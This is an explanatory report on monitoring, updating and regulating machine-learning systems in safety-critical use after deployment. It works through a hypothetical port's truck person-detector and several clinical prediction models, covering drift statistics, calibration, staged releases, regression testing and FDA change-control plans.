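A port that checks its own readiness may be too lenient. The National Academies propose that groups deploying machine learning in safety-critical systems plan their work and submit to outside oversight in a similar way to researchers under institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on human subjects in the United States. Those researchers usually submit their plans before an experiment starts, return for further review as it develops and complete a course on protecting participants. The proposal is part of a broader shift the National Academies recommend, from investigating accidents to having manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. Aviation already works more like this, since the FAA is generally involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US road safety regulator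 more often gets involved near the end.

For the second port, a board might consist of a safety engineer, a dock worker and a manager from another port. It would read the safety case, the acceptance results and the maintenance plan, and the port would have to return to the board when the developer released a new version. The case for such a board is in one respect stronger here than in medical research, because a dock worker who crosses the yard has little choice about being near the trucks, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial can read a consent form and decline.

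The comparison also suggests weaknesses. Ethics boards have a reputation for delay and paperwork, and many belong to the institution whose research they review. A board that only reads plans won't find out that the gates are propped open. A review board would also need members who understand both machine learning and dock work, and there may not be many of them.

Small deployers object that they may lack the capacity to meet strict duties. The American Hospital Association says that some hospitals, particularly rural ones and those serving poorer patients, may not have the staff for governance and continuing measurement, and that many of these hospitals have not deployed AI tools. Strict duties could therefore deny a useful model to the places with the fewest specialists. Large institutions struggle too. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews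 at academic medical centres, where the process for evaluating AI depended on local resources and was well defined at only some centres.

The association proposes making suppliers responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, offering them voluntary certification, and focusing monitoring on the riskiest tools. It represents hospitals, so it has an interest in moving work to suppliers, but its argument is reasonable for anything that is the same at every site. For example, one laboratory can measure how rain on the lens affects a detector, and 50 ports can use the result.

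Whether the second port's cameras point the right way and who locks its gates on Sundays have to be checked on site, because no certificate can establish either. These checks are the smaller part of the work, taking 15 hours for the acceptance test and perhaps an hour per employee for the photographs. Small ports could share an assessor who travels between them with the dummies. A port that can't manage even that is unlikely to keep the scanners clean every shift, and should probably stay with human drivers for now.

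## Detecting when performance falls in service

Suppose the second port's detector passes its acceptance test, a manager signs for it, and the trucks start work. In the first months, the detector misses one person in 1,000, which is the most the port can tolerate. A year later it misses three in 1,000, although nobody has changed it. With 10,000 encounters a month, that means 30 misses instead of 10. Staff may not notice, because the laser scanner usually stops the truck, but the port should now expect an injury about every 33 months instead of every 100. To detect the decline before someone gets hurt, the port has to keep measuring the detector's performance in service.

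### Why a working model gets worse

The simplest cause is a change in what the model encounters. Suppose the detector misses one in ten people who wear dark green overalls and almost nobody else. If the port hires a contractor whose staff wear them, and their share of encounters grows from 1 to 3 percent, the overall miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, call this data drift. They use "concept drift" for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, where the same input should now get a different answer. For example, *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* mentions updated treatment guidelines. If a new treatment works better, patients with the same test results will do better than before, and a model trained on old records will overestimate their risk. At the port, the safety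 manager might decide that trucks must also stop for people sitting in parked vans. The detector would then be wrong to ignore those people, even though the images are the same as before.

New equipment or working practices can change the data even when the people and the right answers stay the same. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can follow up with them. In March 2023, Clalit began using a new kit for one of its blood tests. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in that test's results by the middle of the year, and that the results continued to diverge over the next 18 months. A shift in one of the 48 inputs may or may not have made the predictions noticeably worse, so the alarm was a reason to investigate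 but did not prove a decline. Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect, and *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) lists updates to diagnosis codes among the causes of decline in clinical models.

The hardest cause to detect is feedback, in which acting on the model's output alters the data. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the example of an early warning that leads doctors to treat a patient sooner. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and early treatment saves half of the 40. The records then show only 20 cases, and an analyst may conclude that the model overstates the risk twofold. If the hospital lowers the scores in response, some patients will lose the treatment that was keeping them well. Feedback could also affect the port if dockers learn that the trucks always stop and begin to step out later.

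### From the log to the alarm

Monitoring begins with a log of each encounter, in which the port might record the time, the lane, the light level, the detector's version and confidence score, and whether the laser scanner stopped the truck.

The port then has to establish what really happened, which usually takes the most work. Reviewers need to find encounters without relying on the detector, for example by watching randomly chosen stretches of video and marking every person, because its detections leave out everyone it missed. If each encounter takes a minute, reviewing 1,000 a month takes 17 hours, and 10,000 takes 167 hours, roughly a full-time job.

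Hospitals need similar checks if they let AI report X-rays without a radiologist. Radiology departments normally monitor quality by auditing discrepancies between reports, but they can't do this once radiologists stop taking part. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

The remaining steps are to compute a statistic, compare it with a limit and alert somebody who can act. The port's plan might look like this:

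| Signal | How soon it is available | Alarm | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late camera images | Seconds | More than 1 percent of a truck's images in ten minutes | The remote operator, who parks the truck |
| Changes in light, weather and clothing | A week | A stability index above 0.25 | The engineer responsible for the detector |
| Misses in 5,000 reviewed encounters | A month | Ten or more misses | The safety manager |
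| Misses in 400 staged night encounters | Three months | 20 or more misses | The safety manager |

The last column is easy to neglect. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told health systems to settle "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Different people may need the power to override one result, suspend a device across a unit and bring it back into use.

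Developers and deployers can share the monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns algorithmic drift and system stability to the developer, and the safety of the clinical workflow to the adopting organisation. This split is sensible if the developer can see enough data, but the same paper warns that data silos may prevent this. For example, the developer of the port's system can't count misses if the video never leaves the port.

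### Comparing this month's inputs with the old ones

Many monitors look only at inputs, because those are available immediately. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers sort the inputs into groups and compare each group's share at present with its share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of inputs in group *i* during the reference period, and *aᵢ* is the share now. If no share has changed, the index is zero. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

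In the first port's wet season, the share of encounters in heavy rain rose from 1 to 20 percent. With only two groups, rain and no rain, the index is:

(0.20 − 0.01) × ln(0.20/0.01) + (0.80 − 0.99) × ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ 0.61

That is far above 0.25, so the alarm would go off. The share of green overalls, however, rises only from 1 to 3 percent, which gives an index of about 0.02. The miss rate has tripled, but the index shows almost no change because it doesn't account for which inputs the detector is more likely to miss. It can also raise a false alarm, for example when everyone switches from orange vests to yellow ones that the detector recognizes equally well. And it cannot detect a change that affects only the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because the inputs stay the same.

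*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a simulated classifier with 22 inputs. As conditions changed, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One monitor compared each input's distribution with a reference, using a measure related to the PSI. It raised occasional alarms even before anything had changed, and its alarms did not track the real drift. A second monitor, which analyzed the inputs jointly, never raised an alarm.

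Testing many inputs at once makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 22 independent inputs has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per check, about 20 percent of checks will produce at least one. Engineers can raise the alarm thresholds to prevent this, but then they miss smaller changes. Input monitors are still useful for detecting a new test kit or a dirty lens, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is still working.

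### How many encounters the port has to check

Counting misses is more direct. When misses are rare and independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the port expects λ misses in a month, the probability of exactly *m* is:

P(*m*) = e^(−λ) × λᵐ / *m*!

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 encounters in a month. They expect 10 misses at the old rate of 0.1 percent and 30 at the new rate of 0.3 percent. If the port sets its alarm at 17 misses, it will go off in more than 99 percent of months at the new rate. It will also go off falsely in about 3 percent of months at the old rate, or roughly once every three years.

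If reviewers check only 1,000 encounters, they expect one miss at the old rate and three at the new one, which are much harder to tell apart. An alarm at four misses catches the rise in only about 35 percent of months, with false alarms in about 2 percent. With 5,000 encounters and an alarm at ten misses, the port catches the rise 93 percent of the time, with about 3 percent false alarms, for half the work of checking every encounter. The plan above therefore uses 5,000.

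A port that can afford only 1,000 checks can do better by carrying evidence over from month to month. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of misses this month, and *k* is an allowance set between the old and new expected numbers, in this case 2. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good months can't offset later bad ones. Suppose the port raises the alarm when the total reaches 3, and the reviewers find 3, 2, 3 and 3 misses in successive months. The monthly totals are then 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the alarm goes off in the fourth month, even though no single month reached four misses.

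| Encounters checked a month | Alarm | Average time until a false alarm | Average time to catch the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 misses in a month | 37 months | 1 month |
| 5,000 | 10 misses in a month | 31 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,000 | 4 misses in a month | 53 months | 2.8 months |
| 1,000 | 5 misses in a month | 273 months | 5.4 months |
| 1,000 | Running total of 3 | 152 months | 3.4 months |

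The running total takes slightly longer to detect a drop in performance than the alarm at four misses but gives about a third as many false alarms. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on shared monitoring, cites earlier work that used such charts to track clinical AI. The chart may not detect a rise in expected misses from 1 to 1.5 a month, because 1.5 is still below the allowance and the total will usually fall back to zero. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but one docker who crosses the same lane every day in the same dark jacket could cause four misses by himself.

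All the rules in the table use the yard's average, which can stay steady while the detector gets worse for a small group. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, therefore recommends monitoring subgroups separately. At the port, the obvious subgroup is people in the lanes at night, but the port allows at most 20 night encounters a month. If the night miss rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, expected misses would rise only from about seven to 14 a year. The plan therefore includes 400 staged encounters every three months. An alarm at 20 misses would catch the doubling in more than 80 percent of tests, and would go off in about 2 percent of tests if the rate were still 3 percent. At three minutes per encounter, each round of 400 takes 20 hours.

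Pooling data across sites has the same drawback. Suppose ten ports each review 1,000 encounters a month and send the counts to the developer. If a new detector version triples the miss rate everywhere, the developer will almost certainly see it within a month. But if the rate triples at only one port, the expected monthly total rises from 10 misses to 12, and an alarm set at 17 would detect the change in about 10 percent of months. Each port therefore needs its own chart as well.

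### Calibration drift

Hospitals often use a model's output as a probability, so they also need to know whether a predicted risk of 10 percent still means 10 percent. To check this, analysts compare the predicted risk *p* with the actual risk *q* among patients whose outcomes they know, using two adjustable numbers:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In a perfectly calibrated model, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme: high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the actual risk is lower than predicted at every level. Analysts can recalculate and plot both numbers each month.

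Kopanitsa studied a hospital model that predicts which patients will need intensive care within 24 hours. After its first six months in service, the model had a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from a single fit, a predicted risk of 60 percent means an actual risk of about 48 percent, and a predicted risk of 7 percent means an actual risk of about 10 percent. A ward that acts when the predicted risk reaches 10 percent would then miss some patients whose actual risk is that high.

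The area under the curve (AUC) may barely shift after such a change, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. For example, it stays the same if every score is halved. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should treat calibration error over time as a primary clinical risk and report how long it lasts and how severe it becomes.

Calibration also has limits as a measure of performance. Opposite errors in two groups can cancel out in the average, as the detector's confidence errors did by day and by night. Acting on a prediction can change the outcome and so distort the measured calibration, as with the patients whom early treatment saved. Calibration also can't be computed until the outcomes are known.

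### When outcomes arrive late or never

The delay before outcomes are known varies widely between tasks. For the four models Kopanitsa studied, it was one to three days for an intensive care model, three to 14 days for a sepsis model, one to four weeks for a model based on scans, and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic model. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how such delays affect an alarm based on precision. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after performance began to fall. A one-week delay postponed it by several simulation steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are typical of mental health outcomes, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

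In the meantime, hospitals can watch for indirect signs. *TRIAGE* suggests tracking shifts in the predicted risks, the model's confidence and the inputs, then retesting the model on new patients. Kopanitsa recommends watching for missing or late data. In the models for intensive care and sepsis, the largest increases in missing data involved recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Calibration tended to worsen as these gaps grew or soon afterwards. Together with related measures such as data delays, the gaps accounted for 21 to 28 percentage points of the variation in calibration, while changes in the patient population accounted for 5 to 7.

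These associations may not be causal, since a new records system or a busier ward could both delay the data and change how patients fare. Missing data is still worth monitoring because a hospital can measure it immediately and often fix it without changing the model.

The operators of an AI system never learn how some cases turned out. If an X-ray model misses a small tumour, the patient may be diagnosed years later at another hospital, and nobody may connect the two events. If a truck passes a docker it failed to detect and the docker doesn't notice, the only record is a stretch of video. Of the methods described here, only random review can find such cases, which justifies much of its cost.

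### How quickly deployed models have declined

Researchers have known for years that the performance of clinical models can decline over time. Kopanitsa cites Minne and colleagues, who found that the performance of a model predicting deaths in intensive care changed over time. *Beyond P-Values* cites four studies from 2019 to 2021 as evidence that calibration can deteriorate as patients, measurements and clinical practice change. Kopanitsa also quotes Finlayson and colleagues, who called such shifts in medical data "the rule rather than the exception".

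Kopanitsa's study is among the most detailed recent evidence. It followed four models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Each model made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The table gives figures for the original validation, the first six months of use and the period after that.

| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
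|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration clearly deteriorated within six months, while the AUC hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the decline much later. The outpatient model declined least overall. Its AUC fell by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error, although its calibration also worsened. The scan model is an exception to Kopanitsa's general conclusion that calibration fails first. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration slope deteriorated less than any other model's.

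Kopanitsa studied only four models from one organisation, so the results can't show how fast clinical AI usually declines. The study also excluded models that staff had retrained or adjusted while it was running, so the results describe performance without maintenance. They don't show how many patients were harmed, because the study measured the models' performance and not the effect on care.

A test on computer security data found a similar pattern outside medicine. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on the first three months of a dataset and tested it separately on each later month. The AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1 percent of harmless files flagged 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another. For a company that scans a million harmless files a month, that would mean up to 6,200 false alarms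 instead of 1,000. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3 to 18 percent of the monthly total. The detector caught 70 to 96 percent of it, compared with 97 to 99 percent of malware from familiar families.

Not every model declined: on a second malware dataset, another detector caught 99.85 to 99.96 percent of malware throughout a test, though the test lasted only four months. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* reports that training a model for a range of plausible future changes, instead of fitting only the latest data, can make it more stable. The study used records from two US health systems, one covering 2005 to 2021, to predict suicide risk. Its models were more stable than the alternatives through a change in diagnosis codes and the pandemic, without retraining on later data. Such a method can reduce the need for maintenance, but it prepares a model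 only for changes within the range used in training.

These results suggest that a deployer shouldn't assume a fixed rate of decline. Testing once a year would have been too infrequent for the sepsis model and perhaps unnecessary for the second malware detector. It seems more sensible to test often in the first months, then less often if the model proves stable.

### What monitoring tools are built for

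Much of the published work on monitoring addresses problems other than the port's. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 sources up to early 2025, made up of 100 academic publications and 36 items of gray literature, such as preprints, company websites and software documentation. The gray literature gave declining performance as a reason for monitoring more often than the academic papers did (28 against 13 percent), while the academic papers more often mentioned safety violations (17 against 8 percent). The gray literature also mentioned the shortage of data on true outcomes more often (8 against 3 percent), and Naveed and colleagues suggest that academic researchers often assume such data are available.

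Only eight of the 136 sources in the review had the explicit goal of monitoring performance when few or no true outcomes are available. Two had the goal of evaluating monitoring methods, and one had the goal of preventing alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many alarms that they stop responding. A port or hospital can therefore choose from many tools but will find little evidence about which ones work. The review also left out large language models, which many hospitals now use to write up consultations.

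### The ECRI contract

In the United States, no central body tracks how well medical AI performs after hospitals start using it. In 2025, the FDA asked the public how to detect and handle changes in AI devices' performance over time. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor such devices in real-world use. Schabacker had mentioned the contract in November, when he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the system. He gave no contract value or timetable.

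*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish the results in evaluation reports and on public dashboards. Participating hospitals will form an advisory group. Hospital recruitment is open until March 2027. If the 12 months begin when recruitment ends, the data won't be complete until spring 2028.

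The project could fill a gap, since more than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation and most hospitals see only their own results. Comparing hospitals' results might reveal that a device fails wherever a certain scanner is in use, which no single hospital could discover. But hospitals that volunteer will probably have more staff and better records than most. The independent and low-margin hospitals that test their models least may not join, and a device may perform worst at those hospitals. National averages could also hide a decline at one hospital, just as the developer's pooled count hides one at a single port. The dashboards will be much more useful if they show results by site and device version.

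### What incident reports can reveal

ECRI also collects reports of individual failures through its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports about medical devices, free of charge, since 1972. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. By November 2026, ECRI had added a category for AI errors, including those staff caught before they reached a patient. Hospitals may have separate legal duties to report to state or federal authorities.

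Such reports can't show how often a device fails. Suppose the port's staff report one miss in 20. At ten misses a month, the safety manager receives about six reports a year, and at 30 misses a month about 18. But the manager would also receive about 18 if the detector still missed ten a month and staff became three times as likely to report each miss. ECRI is now asking hospitals across the country to report AI errors, so reports will probably increase whether or not the devices get worse. A low number doesn't show that failures are rare, because few people report problems with medical devices. For this reason, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* concludes that relying on such reports is likely to be insufficient.

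People also can't report errors they don't recognise. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not represent hospitals in general. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes, which write up consultations, so the figures are weak evidence about diagnostic devices.

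Reports are much better than charts at revealing kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. If a truck starts to move while a lasher is under the trailer, the port's charts may show nothing, because neither the AI nor the reviewers looking for people on the video can see him. One report from the lasher is enough for the safety manager to stop the work and find out why nobody had immobilised the truck.

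## Updating the model and keeping its safety argument valid

At the second port, the monitoring alarm goes off. Misses have risen from 10 a month to 30, and the reviewers find that nearly all of them involve people in the dark green overalls of a new contractor. The developer offers a new version of the detector, trained on more images of people in these overalls. Installing it takes a few minutes, but every test result in the port's safety case comes from the old version. The port has to find out which of its safety claims still hold before the new version controls a truck.

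### What goes into a maintenance plan

As the National Academies note, most rules for safety-critical systems already require version control, and new tests and certification after a change. The committee expects learned components to need more than this, such as procedures for regular model updates and for changes in the operating environment or the safety requirements themselves. The port's maintenance plan might look like this:

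| Part | What the plan states |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A monitoring alarm, an unexplained near miss, a new version from the developer, or a change to the yard |
| New data | Reviewers save every missed person and a random sample of other encounters. The port keeps some of both for testing and never gives them to the developer |
| Type of update | The engineer tries the smallest change that could fix the fault |
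| Regression tests | Both versions run on 10,000 stored encounters, and a person reviews every new miss |
| Staged release | The new version only records at first, then controls two trucks for two weeks, then the whole fleet |
| Rollback | The old version stays on every truck, and the remote operator can restore it within ten minutes |
| Documents | Each limitation entry names a detector version and lapses when that version changes |
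| Budget | 1,140 staff hours a year |
| Named people | The engineer proposes an update and the safety manager approves it. Each has a deputy |
| End of support | The date of the developer's last update. The port decides on a replacement a year earlier |

Monitoring takes most of the time. Reviewing 5,000 encounters a month at a minute each takes 1,000 hours a year, and the quarterly night tests take another 80. Four updates a year, each with a 15-hour acceptance test, add 60. The total is about two-thirds of a full-time job.

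While the new version only records, the old one still controls the trucks. Reviewers can concentrate on the few encounters where the two disagree, but the random video reviews have to continue because this comparison won't reveal people whom both versions miss. The new version then controls two of the 30 trucks for two weeks, in which they have about 310 encounters with people. If it misses 1 percent of people, it has a 96 percent chance of missing at least one of the 310, but at 0.3 percent the chance is only 61 percent. Starting with two trucks is useful mainly because a bad version encounters about 310 people instead of more than 4,600.

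In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update without staging it, and the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike afterwards introduced staged releases for updates of that type.

To roll back, the port needs the old model, its settings and any software it depends on. It also needs the old limitation entries, because the old version still misses people in green overalls. The longer the new version has been running, the more likely other software is to depend on it.

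### Recalibrating or retraining

The smallest useful change to a model is often recalibration, which adjusts its scores without changing the rest of the model. The simplest form adds a constant to correct the intercept, and a slightly larger correction also changes the slope. Retraining can alter the model's answer to any input, so it needs more data and a full set of new tests.

*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) compares these options using a statistical test that recommends the simplest update whose accuracy is close to that of the more complex ones. In simulations, the test generally recommended adding a constant when only the overall rate of outcomes changed, and it recommended refitting the whole model when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed. The recommended updates calibrated the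 model at least as well as more complex ones did. With records from US veterans' hospitals, though, the test chose simpler updates than later performance justified when the samples of new data were small.

The results suggest that routine retraining is often unnecessary, but recalibration can't correct every decline in performance. In the sepsis model that Kopanitsa followed, recalibration could have corrected the calibration slope but not the fall in AUC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

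The port has a similar choice between lowering the confidence threshold at which the trucks brake and retraining the detector. With a lower threshold, the trucks might brake for some of the people in green overalls, but they would also make more needless stops. If the detector scores those people near zero, only retraining will help.

### When a better version is worse for some people

The port runs both versions on 10,000 stored encounters from its first months, when only 100 of the people wore green overalls. The new version misses six people instead of ten, but the old version detected four of those six.

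| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 9,986 | 4 | 9,990 |
| Old version misses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 9,994 | 6 | 10,000 |

Engineers call the four new misses regressions. They occur because retraining adjusts the model's parameters to suit the new examples, and those parameters also affect its answers to everything else. The developer's average improves as long as retraining corrects more errors than it introduces.

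Even the improvement is uncertain. The two versions gave different results in 12 cases, and the new one was better in eight. If neither version were better overall, the new one would still do better in at least eight of the 12 about 19 percent of the time.

The reviewers then find that all four regressions are missed lashers carrying steel rods. The stored set contains only 40 such people, so the new version missed 10 percent of them, and the true rate could be from about 3 to 24 percent. These lashers are also in more danger than most people. The port's safety case assumes that nine in ten people step clear if both the detector and the laser scanner fail. Suppose only half of the lashers carrying rods can.

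The safety manager, who is the port's safety authority, makes the choice. Green overalls are now three times as common as in the stored set, so the table uses current traffic. It also assumes, as before, that the scanner stops the truck in 99 of every 100 misses.

| Choice | Expected misses a month | Average time between injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 30 | 33 months |
| Install the new version | 10 | 38 months |
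| Install the new version and keep people with rods out of the truck lanes | 6 | 167 months |
| Run both versions and stop if either detects a person | 6 | 167 months |

The new version cuts misses by two-thirds, but injuries become only slightly less frequent. It meets the target of ten misses a month but not the limit of one injury in 100 months that the target was meant to ensure. Banning rods from the lanes solves this if lashers follow the rule on busy nights. Running both versions doesn't depend on the lashers, but it needs more computing power and adds needless stops. If each version makes 50 needless stops a month, the two together will make between 50 and 100.

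The safety manager could also reject the update, ask the developer to retrain with images of people carrying rods, and slow the trucks in the meantime. Alternatively, the contractor's staff could wear orange vests over their overalls. If staged tests show that the old detector recognises staff wearing the vests, the port may not need an update.

It seems sensible to have a person review each new miss and to stop the release if the misses have something in common. A rule against any new miss would be simpler, but it would block nearly every update, including ones that prevent injuries.

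Regressions can do more damage when people have adapted to the old version. At the port, for example, lashers with rods have had a year to learn that the trucks stop for them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make people and AI perform worse together, because users have learned when to trust the old one. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training did not prevent new errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old model. They proposed penalising such errors during retraining, which may reduce overall accuracy.

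### Tracing each change to the claims it affects

An update makes only some of the evidence in a safety case out of date. Engineers link each claim to the tests and assumptions that support it, and label each test with the versions and conditions it covered. When something changes, they use these links and labels to find which evidence is out of date and which claims depend on it.

| Change | Evidence or assumption to check | Claim affected |
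|---|---|---|
| New detector version | All detector tests | The number of people missed by day and night, and how many of them step clear |
| New floodlights | Night tests and the 50-lux limit | The number of people missed at night |
| New scanner software | Scanner tests | The scanner stops the truck in 99 of every 100 misses |
| New cleaning contractor | Cleaning of the scanner every shift | The scanner stops the truck in 99 of every 100 misses |

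The people the new version of the detector misses move more slowly than those the old version missed, so the update affects the claim about stepping clear. That claim is easy to overlook because the detector doesn't affect how fast people move. An engineer who checked only the tests of the changed component would have approved the update.

Tracing also saves work. New scanner software doesn't affect the detector's miss rate, so the port doesn't have to repeat the 400 night encounters. But if the two components share a computer, the port does need to test them together, since the new software could delay the camera images.

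### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them. One was for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart.

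FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes in enough detail for reviewers to assess them. For heart imaging software, a plan could say "work with two additional ultrasound probes", but "improve accuracy" would be too vague. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

The manufacturer then explains how, for each change, it will collect and label data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update to users. It sets the pass mark before seeing any results, which makes it harder to justify a disappointing update afterwards.

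The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how its tests control those risks. The manufacturer also considers the changes in combination, because support for a new probe and a faster model, for example, might each be safe alone but cause errors together.

According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, after approval manufacturers document minor changes internally if the plan covers them, and otherwise seek a focused review or make a new submission. This can get a fix to patients months sooner, but its safety depends heavily on the pass mark. Under a plan that required only that total misses not increase, the port's developer could have released the new detector without anyone examining the four lashers. A better plan would set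 a limit for each important group and require a review of new errors.

### Updates to road vehicles and aircraft

For road vehicles, United Nations Regulation No. 156 has the authorities approve the carmaker's process for managing updates instead of a list of future changes. The regulation has been in force since 2021 and applies in the EU and Japan, among other places. Before each update, the carmaker has to check whether it affects any function that the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker has to contact the authorities. Otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record.

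The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails or stops halfway. This doesn't protect drivers from an update that installs correctly and then misjudges an articulated bus, so carmakers still need regression tests and staged release.

The United States has no equivalent approval step. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Cruise needed no federal approval for the software release that caused its bus crash. Without an approval step, the company was able to correct the fault quickly, but carmakers can also release a faulty update just as quickly.

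Aviation regulators are more cautious about models that change in service. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained before deployment but not those that learn in service. Neither document is binding. When a manufacturer updates a fixed model in a certified aircraft, the usual procedures for design changes apply, and major changes need the regulator's approval.

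A fixed model is much easier to assess, because the version in the aircraft is the one that engineers tested. Drift can still affect it, for example if airports redesign the signs it reads. For the port, the best compromise is probably to learn from new data continually but install only numbered, tested versions.

### When another company supplies the model

Some developers don't control the model their product uses. For example, a company might build a device that answers patients' questions using a general-purpose model that another firm trains and runs on its own servers. If that firm changes the model, the device's behavior can change in every hospital at once without its maker doing anything.

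The usual protection is version pinning, in which the device requests one specific version of the model instead of the newest, so the model should stay the same until the device maker chooses to switch. But pinning works only while the supplier keeps that version available, and it covers only the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists other parts that can change, including the prompts, the safety filters and the method for retrieving information.

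The device maker therefore needs enough notice to retest the device and get any approval it needs. Suppose testing a new version takes six weeks, an FDA review takes five months and hospitals need two weeks to install the update. The maker needs about seven months' notice. If the supplier gives three, the maker has to withdraw the device for four months or run it on an unapproved model. Hall Render recommends reviewing contracts for terms on versions, update notices, audits and contingency plans.

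A technical check can back up the contract. In 2024, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices authorised, asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes by a cloud supplier. Such a test should detect a sudden, large change by the next morning, but it may miss one that affects only cases outside the test set. The lashers would have been such a case if nobody had stored images of them.

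### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up these problems in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It contains 26 questions, and the agency accepted comments until 19 October.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways the FDA expects these devices to change. The device maker may update or retrain the software, the model may continue to evolve, or the supplier of the underlying model may update it. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. It also asks how device makers should detect and evaluate suppliers'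 changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this.

One proposal is for the maker to rerun the tests from the original application after a change to the device and compare the results with the first set. This is similar to the port's regression test and has the same weakness if the maker compares only total scores. Generative AI can also give different answers each time it runs, so the maker would have to repeat each case several times to distinguish a regression from ordinary variation.

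The agency suggests that predetermined change control plans could cover some changes. Hall Render points out that a plan has to describe changes in advance, while generative systems may evolve in ways that are hard to specify. A device maker can hardly describe what its supplier will do next year, but it could commit to a fixed set of tests and agree not to switch to any version that fails them.

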